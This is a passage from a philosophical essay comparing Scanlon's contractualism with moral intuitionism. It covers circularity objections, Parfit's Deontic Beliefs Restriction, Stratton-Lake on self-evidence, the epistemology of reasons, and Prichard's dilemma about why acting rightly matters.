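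Thomson's supporters could use this against Scanlon. If the puppy's pain is enough to make it wrong to torture the puppy, the baby's pain should be enough too. Scanlon can agree and add that the torturer wrongs the baby in a further way. But people would be just as horrified if the baby had an illness that would kill it within a week, so their horror seems to have little to do with the reasoning adult it might have become. In this example, at least, Scanlon seems to have explained an additional wrong and not the main one.

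### Objections that assume the verdict

People naturally object to a principle in moral terms, saying that it permits cruelty or is unfair. Critics including Blackburn and Philip Pettit think that contractualists then rely on the judgments they were supposed to explain. Suikkanen replies that Scanlon's restriction to personal reasons excludes some of these objections. Nobody can reject a principle just because it leads to great inequality or fails to maximise the general good, since neither is a burden on anyone in particular. A poor woman can still object to what poverty does to her own life.

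Cruelty is harder to exclude, because a particular person suffers from it. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty *thick*, meaning that they both describe and evaluate an act. Suikkanen proposes that people who apply the test use only the descriptive part. They compare the severe physical or psychological damage with the reasons for wanting to cause it, and through that comparison they reach the condemnation that the word "cruel" expresses. Williams doubted that anyone could separate the two parts without losing something. Severe damage is also a poor definition of cruelty, since some surgical operations cause it. But to object to torture, it is enough to say how much it hurts, without using the word "cruel".

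Parfit's Deontic Beliefs Restriction, named in *On What Matters*, bars people applying a contractualist formula from appealing to their beliefs about which acts are wrong. Without this restriction, a man who thinks dancing is wrong could reject every principle that permits dancing on the ground that it permits something wrong, and then conclude that dancing is wrong because he can reject those principles. Scanlon agrees that his account would be trivial if people could use wrongness in this way.

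The rule applies only while someone is using the test, so Maya may still count her certainty about the baby as evidence when she decides whether to accept contractualism. But the rule can make it harder to defend judgments that seem certain. Thomson was so sure that the surgeon may not cut up the healthy young man that she treated it as a datum. A contractualist has to put that certainty aside and ask what the young man can say about his own life that the five patients can't say about theirs. As the trolley cases showed, the contractualist may struggle to find an answer. This difficulty is also evidence that the test adds something to intuition. Suikkanen points out that critics accuse contractualists of reaching counterintuitive verdicts about numbers, which would make little sense if contractualists were only repeating what people already believed.

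We also can't easily be sure that we have obeyed the rule. Brad Hooker doubts that we can decide how far a duty like Scanlon's Rescue Principle extends without relying on untested moral intuitions about how much people owe to those in need. Another critic, MacLeod, concludes that contractualism becomes one more objectionable form of intuitionism.

### What circularity would spoil

Scanlon most recently argues, in the 2025 draft, that moral content in a justification is a problem only if it defeats the justification's aim. When people argue about a particular act, they want to know whether it is wrong and why. Their argument fails if it assumes the answer, but it may mention rights and duties, as Maya would if she told Tom that Ben has a right to keep his diary private. Scanlon therefore concludes that intuitionists don't argue in a circle, though Ross may limit how much he can explain by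 explaining wrongness in terms of prima facie duties.

A philosopher who gives a general account of right and wrong has a different aim. She has to pick out features that strike people as morally relevant and explain why the obvious verdicts are obvious. Scanlon thinks she can rely on some moral claims here too. Relying on them makes her account less complete but doesn't make it fail.

Relying on moral claims is a bigger problem when the aim is to explain why people should treat moral conclusions as authoritative, so Scanlon can't answer White just by saying that people have a right to their organs.

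Scanlon admits that his test is moral in a broad sense, because it requires people to consider everyone's reasons and treat similar reasons as equally important. He says that this is an appealing way to live with others. Saying instead that people are morally entitled to such treatment would defeat his purpose.

This answers critics who think that any moral content would ruin the theory. It is less effective against MacLeod, because Scanlon also concedes that which reasons are relevant to a decision is broadly a moral question. Suppose a viewer asks why the pleasure of millions doesn't count against rescuing Jones, and Scanlon replies that people don't owe it to each other to count it. His reply doesn't explain why she should care about what people owe to each other.

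### Whether Scanlon is an intuitionist about reasons

Scanlon dislikes the term "moral intuitions", but in *Contractualism and Justification* he denies being suspicious of intuitive thinking about what people should do. He calls it "inescapable" and says the question is which kind is most plausible and informative. His main example is freedom of expression. Suppose a city wants to ban loudspeakers outside a hospital. Someone could consult her intuitions about whether this violates a right to free speech. Scanlon would have her ask how officials are likely to use the power to impose such bans, and how this would affect people's interests in expressing their views, hearing other people's and living in a society with open discussion. She would still need intuitions about how good these reasons are, but she could explain why a ban might be acceptable outside a hospital and not outside a parliament,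 and why the right might have to change when people find new ways to communicate.

Scanlon calls this strategy *normatively reductive*. He tries to explain rights and duties in terms of reasons, but he doesn't try to reduce reasons to facts of psychology or biology. He sees two advantages in this. People's reasons for objecting to certain treatment are simpler than rights, which have complicated exceptions. And we can say that someone has a reason to object without yet saying what anyone is allowed to do.

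If an intuition is a judgment that a person hasn't inferred from other judgments, Scanlon clearly depends on intuitions. He can explain why diary-keepers want control over their secrets, but he eventually has to judge that this reason is good enough, given the reader's curiosity, and he can't derive that judgment from a more basic premise. Parfit counts this in Scanlon's favour, saying Scanlon has shown that people have intuitive beliefs about reasonable grounds for rejecting principles as well as about which acts are wrong. But intuitionism is the view that people can know some *moral* truths directly. Since Scanlon doesn't think claims about reasons are generally moral claims, he could call himself an intuitionist about reasons without being one about right and wrong.

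The distinction is clear for simple judgments. A woman alone on an island could judge that her toothache gives her a reason to pull out the tooth without making any moral judgment. The distinction is less clear for the judgments on which contractualist verdicts depend. People rarely ask whether one person's reason is sufficient to reject a principle for everybody, given everybody else's reasons, unless they are thinking about right and wrong. Ross's basic judgments, such as that promises bind unless something more important overrides them, are openly about duty, but people make them all the time.

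Scanlon and Ross also stop explaining at different points. Ross explains why Nadia should drive Paul to the station by citing the duty her promise creates. Scanlon then explains that duty by citing the reasons people have for wanting assurance. He accepts that an intuitionist could find her principles by seeking reflective equilibrium, as he did, and then use them to explain why particular acts are wrong. He thinks she would lack a more general account of why those principles are correct. But he grants that every explanation has to end somewhere, and that this one may have to end in a set of principles about duty. He also wonders whether starting with freedom of expression misled him, since a person's right over her own body may not work like a right against governments.

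### Self-evidence and understanding

Ross and Audi also claim that their basic moral principles are self-evident. Audi holds that anyone who believes such a principle because she adequately understands it is justified in believing it and knows it. Stratton-Lake (2016) says in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding* that he followed this account for some time but came to find it odd. If someone asked you why you believe that pleasure is better than agony, "Because I understand it" would be a surprising answer.

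Stratton-Lake argues that whatever justifies a belief must be suitably connected to its truth. Understanding "Vixens are female foxes" may justify believing it, because the meaning of the words makes the sentence true. The principles that interest intuitionists aren't true just because of what words mean, so understanding one of them doesn't give anyone evidence for it. He doesn't think Sidgwick and Moore misunderstood the principles of duty they rejected.

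Stratton-Lake thinks the evidence comes from the intuition itself. He follows George Bealer in taking an intuition to be an *intellectual seeming*, in which a claim strikes someone as true, much as a wall looks blue to her. A claim can still seem true to people after they stop believing it. Stratton-Lake still has a strong impression that there are twice as many natural numbers as even numbers, although he knows that there aren't. It also seems to him that if someone is permitted to do something, it must be at least somewhat wrong to try to stop her. But a defender in a football match does nothing wrong by trying to stop a striker from scoring. Audi had treated intuitions as firm beliefs, which makes such cases hard to describe. According to Stratton-Lake, Audi later accepted that some intuitions are not beliefs.

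People still need to understand a claim before its seeming true can justify them in believing it. If a brain implant made a claim seem true to someone who barely understood it, that person would have no more reason to believe it than before. But because the seeming is what justifies the belief, Stratton-Lake advises intuitionists to stop talking about self-evidence. He thinks a self-evident truth is just one that a clear intuition justifies strongly enough for knowledge. He would claim to know that pleasure is better than agony, but not that it is right to pull the lever in a standard trolley case. He compares this with Scanlon's account of goodness, on which to call something good is only to say that its other features give people reasons to favour it.

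Audi could answer that understanding sounds like a strange ground for belief only if understanding means knowing a definition. Someone who fully understands what torturing a baby involves knows what the baby would go through, and it is hard to say what further evidence she would need. This answer has some force, but she also has to see the baby's pain as a reason against the act, and that seems to be a further judgment.

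If intuitionists follow Stratton-Lake's advice, self-evidence no longer separates them from Scanlon, who also starts with judgments that seem true on reflection and treats them all as open to revision. They would still disagree with him about whether the most basic of these judgments are about duties or reasons.

### How anyone could know facts about reasons

A sceptic can ask both Scanlon and the intuitionists why we should trust what seems true when the facts in question can't be seen or measured. In *Being Realistic about Reasons*, Scanlon defends truths about reasons that don't depend on us, and many philosophers suspect that we could know such truths only through a mysterious sixth sense. According to The New York Review of Books, one aim of the book is to refute the assumption that natural science sets the standard for everything real. People who accept that assumption look for strange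 moral counterparts of physical objects and don't find any.

*Being realistic about reflective equilibrium*, a critical notice of the book, reconstructs Scanlon's answer to the sceptic. People need their senses to learn about physical objects because the objects are at a distance and have to affect them somehow. Reasons aren't located in space, so people can learn about them through careful reflection, without a sense organ, as Scanlon thinks they can learn about sets in mathematics.

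The critical notice's main objection is that distance isn't why we need the senses to know about the physical world. A woman is at no distance from herself, but she still needs some causal contact with her body to know that she has short hair. The senses matter because they help explain why beliefs about the physical world match the facts far more often than random guesses would, even though the beliefs and the facts are separate. Light travelling from a cup to someone's eyes, for example, helps explain why she is usually right about where the cup is. On Scanlon's view, facts about reasons are also separate from people's beliefs about them, so if people often know what they have reason to do, something should explain that match as well.

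Reflective equilibrium alone can't explain it. Making judgments coherent brings people closer to the truth only if enough of the judgments were roughly right at the start, and the believer in random killing shows that they may not be. Scanlon also requires that considered judgments seem clearly true to someone informed, careful and unbiased, but such conditions help only people who already have some ability to detect the facts in question. Good light and sobriety help people judge distances because their eyes respond to distance, but they don't help anyone guess lottery numbers.

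Scanlon rejects *constructivist* views, on which truths about reasons are whatever people would conclude if they reasoned correctly. Accepting such a view would close the gap. He could instead say that the match between beliefs and facts has no explanation, which the critical notice treats as a clear disadvantage of his theory but not a refutation.

The gap may be narrower than it looks. For Scanlon, many reasons are ordinary facts, such as the heat of a stove, and those facts affect people. Anyone who has touched a hot stove knows what is bad about it. But this does not explain why people are right to treat such facts as reasons, especially when they must judge which of several reasons is sufficient.

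David Enoch, who also believes in independent truths about value and reasons, has suggested that evolution produced a kind of pre-established harmony by making people inclined to value survival and whatever leads to it. If survival really is at least somewhat good, many of their judgments will be true, even though no fact about goodness caused them. The critical notice counts this as an advantage of Enoch's theory, but it seems Scanlon could use the same explanation. A weakness of the explanation is that it assumes survival is good, which is itself a judgment about value. It also covers judgments about pain and danger better than judgments about diaries. Naturalists have an easier task, because they can say that facts about reasons are natural facts that cause people's beliefs. Scanlon couldn't say this without giving up his claim that such facts are irreducible.

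Intuitionists who believe in independent moral truths don't fare much better. Calling the ability to detect such truths "intuition" doesn't explain how it works. Audi's appeal to understanding might explain why intuitions match truths that hold because of what words mean, but if Stratton-Lake is right, the most important truths in ethics aren't of that kind. Stratton-Lake compares intuitions with visual impressions, but light explains why visual impressions are reliable, and nothing comparable connects people with moral truths. He thinks people may trust how things seem unless they have grounds for doubt, such as learning that they have taken a drug that makes false moral claims seem true. Scanlon can defend judgments about reasons in the same way.

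Scanlon may have a small advantage here. An intuitionist who thinks people know directly both what they have reason to do and what is wrong has two kinds of knowledge to explain. Scanlon hopes to derive the second from the first. The more his judgments about sufficient reasons resemble moral judgments, the smaller this advantage is.

### Whether wrongness is reason enough

Suikkanen distinguishes a further charge, that contractualists supply a motive nobody needs. Any sane person already has enough reason not to torture babies, so it seems pointless to add that she would also like to live with others on terms they couldn't reasonably reject. Prichard would have sympathised, because he thought that people who find their duties irksome and begin to ask why they should do them are asking for a proof of something people can only see for themselves. In his view, someone in doubt about a duty should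 imagine the situation clearly and look again.

Because Scanlon treats reasons as basic, he thinks that someone who concludes that she morally ought to do something can still sensibly ask what reason she has to do it. He considers this a strength of his view, but he recognises that others will call the question illegitimate and say that it leads to scepticism because nobody can answer it.

The question is most pressing when doing the right thing has terrible consequences. Scanlon remarks that when someone could save a life by violating a person's rights, the reason to do it is obvious, and the reason not to is much less clear. If the surgeon lets five patients die rather than kill the young man to save them, their families would find "Because it would have been wrong" a weak explanation.

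Answers to the question of why acting rightly matters tend either to be circular or to appeal to an irrelevant incentive. Scanlon calls this problem Prichard's dilemma, after a similar one Prichard described in 1912. Rieder (2015), in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*, argues that it is a matter of degree, with answers ranging from the nearly empty ("Because it's your duty") to the nearly irrelevant ("Because it will make you happy"). Scanlon's answer in 1998 was the value of *mutual recognition*, the relation between people who live on terms that none of them could reasonably reject. Rieder thinks this is still too close to the empty end. He finds mutual recognition appealing largely because he finds acting rightly appealing, so it doesn't do much to explain why acting rightly matters.

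Rieder then looks for an answer that relies less on morality in one of Scanlon's own examples, in which a friend tells you that he would steal a kidney for you if you ever needed one. This is unnerving because it implies that he leaves your kidneys alone only because he likes you. People have good reason to keep such a man at a distance, so those who respect everyone's claims are more likely to have close relationships. Intimacy is obviously worth having, apart from any moral concern. But Rieder admits that intimacy looks like the wrong sort of reason for acting rightly, and that someone everyone hates might not have that reason. He suggests giving up the assumption that there is a single reason to be moral.

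Scanlon could reply that he never set out to convert people who don't care about morality. As Rieder acknowledges, he wants to explain what people care about when they care about right and wrong, and why it is worth caring about. Hieronymi, whom Rieder quotes, puts this well when she says that wrongdoers deny their victims' standing to help determine the terms on which everyone lives. A reader may recognise in this what has been troubling her about her own conduct, even if it would not have moved her when she didn't care about morality.

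Scanlon stops explaining when he reaches the value of living with others on justifiable terms. An intuitionist can ask why she shouldn't stop earlier, at "It would be wrong". In the draft, Scanlon says that a view about what would satisfactorily answer the question of acceptance is itself moral in a broad sense. If he can rest his case on a broadly moral claim that seems true on reflection, it isn't obvious why she can't do the same. She could add that a longer explanation may even distort the facts, since there would be something odd about a man who left the baby alone because he valued a certain relation with other rational beings.

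But this example helps her less than it seems to. The baby's pain should stop the man, and Scanlon can agree that the pain is reason enough. To show that *wrongness* is reason enough, she needs an act that does no obvious harm. Nadia's promise to publish her dead friend Paul's poems is a better case. Paul won't suffer if she breaks it, and a sick child would benefit. If Nadia keeps it and someone asks why, she will probably say that she promised and that it would be wrong to go back on her word. Scanlon can tell her why people have reason to want such promises to bind, and she may well agree. But she might keep the promise even if she found his explanation unconvincing.
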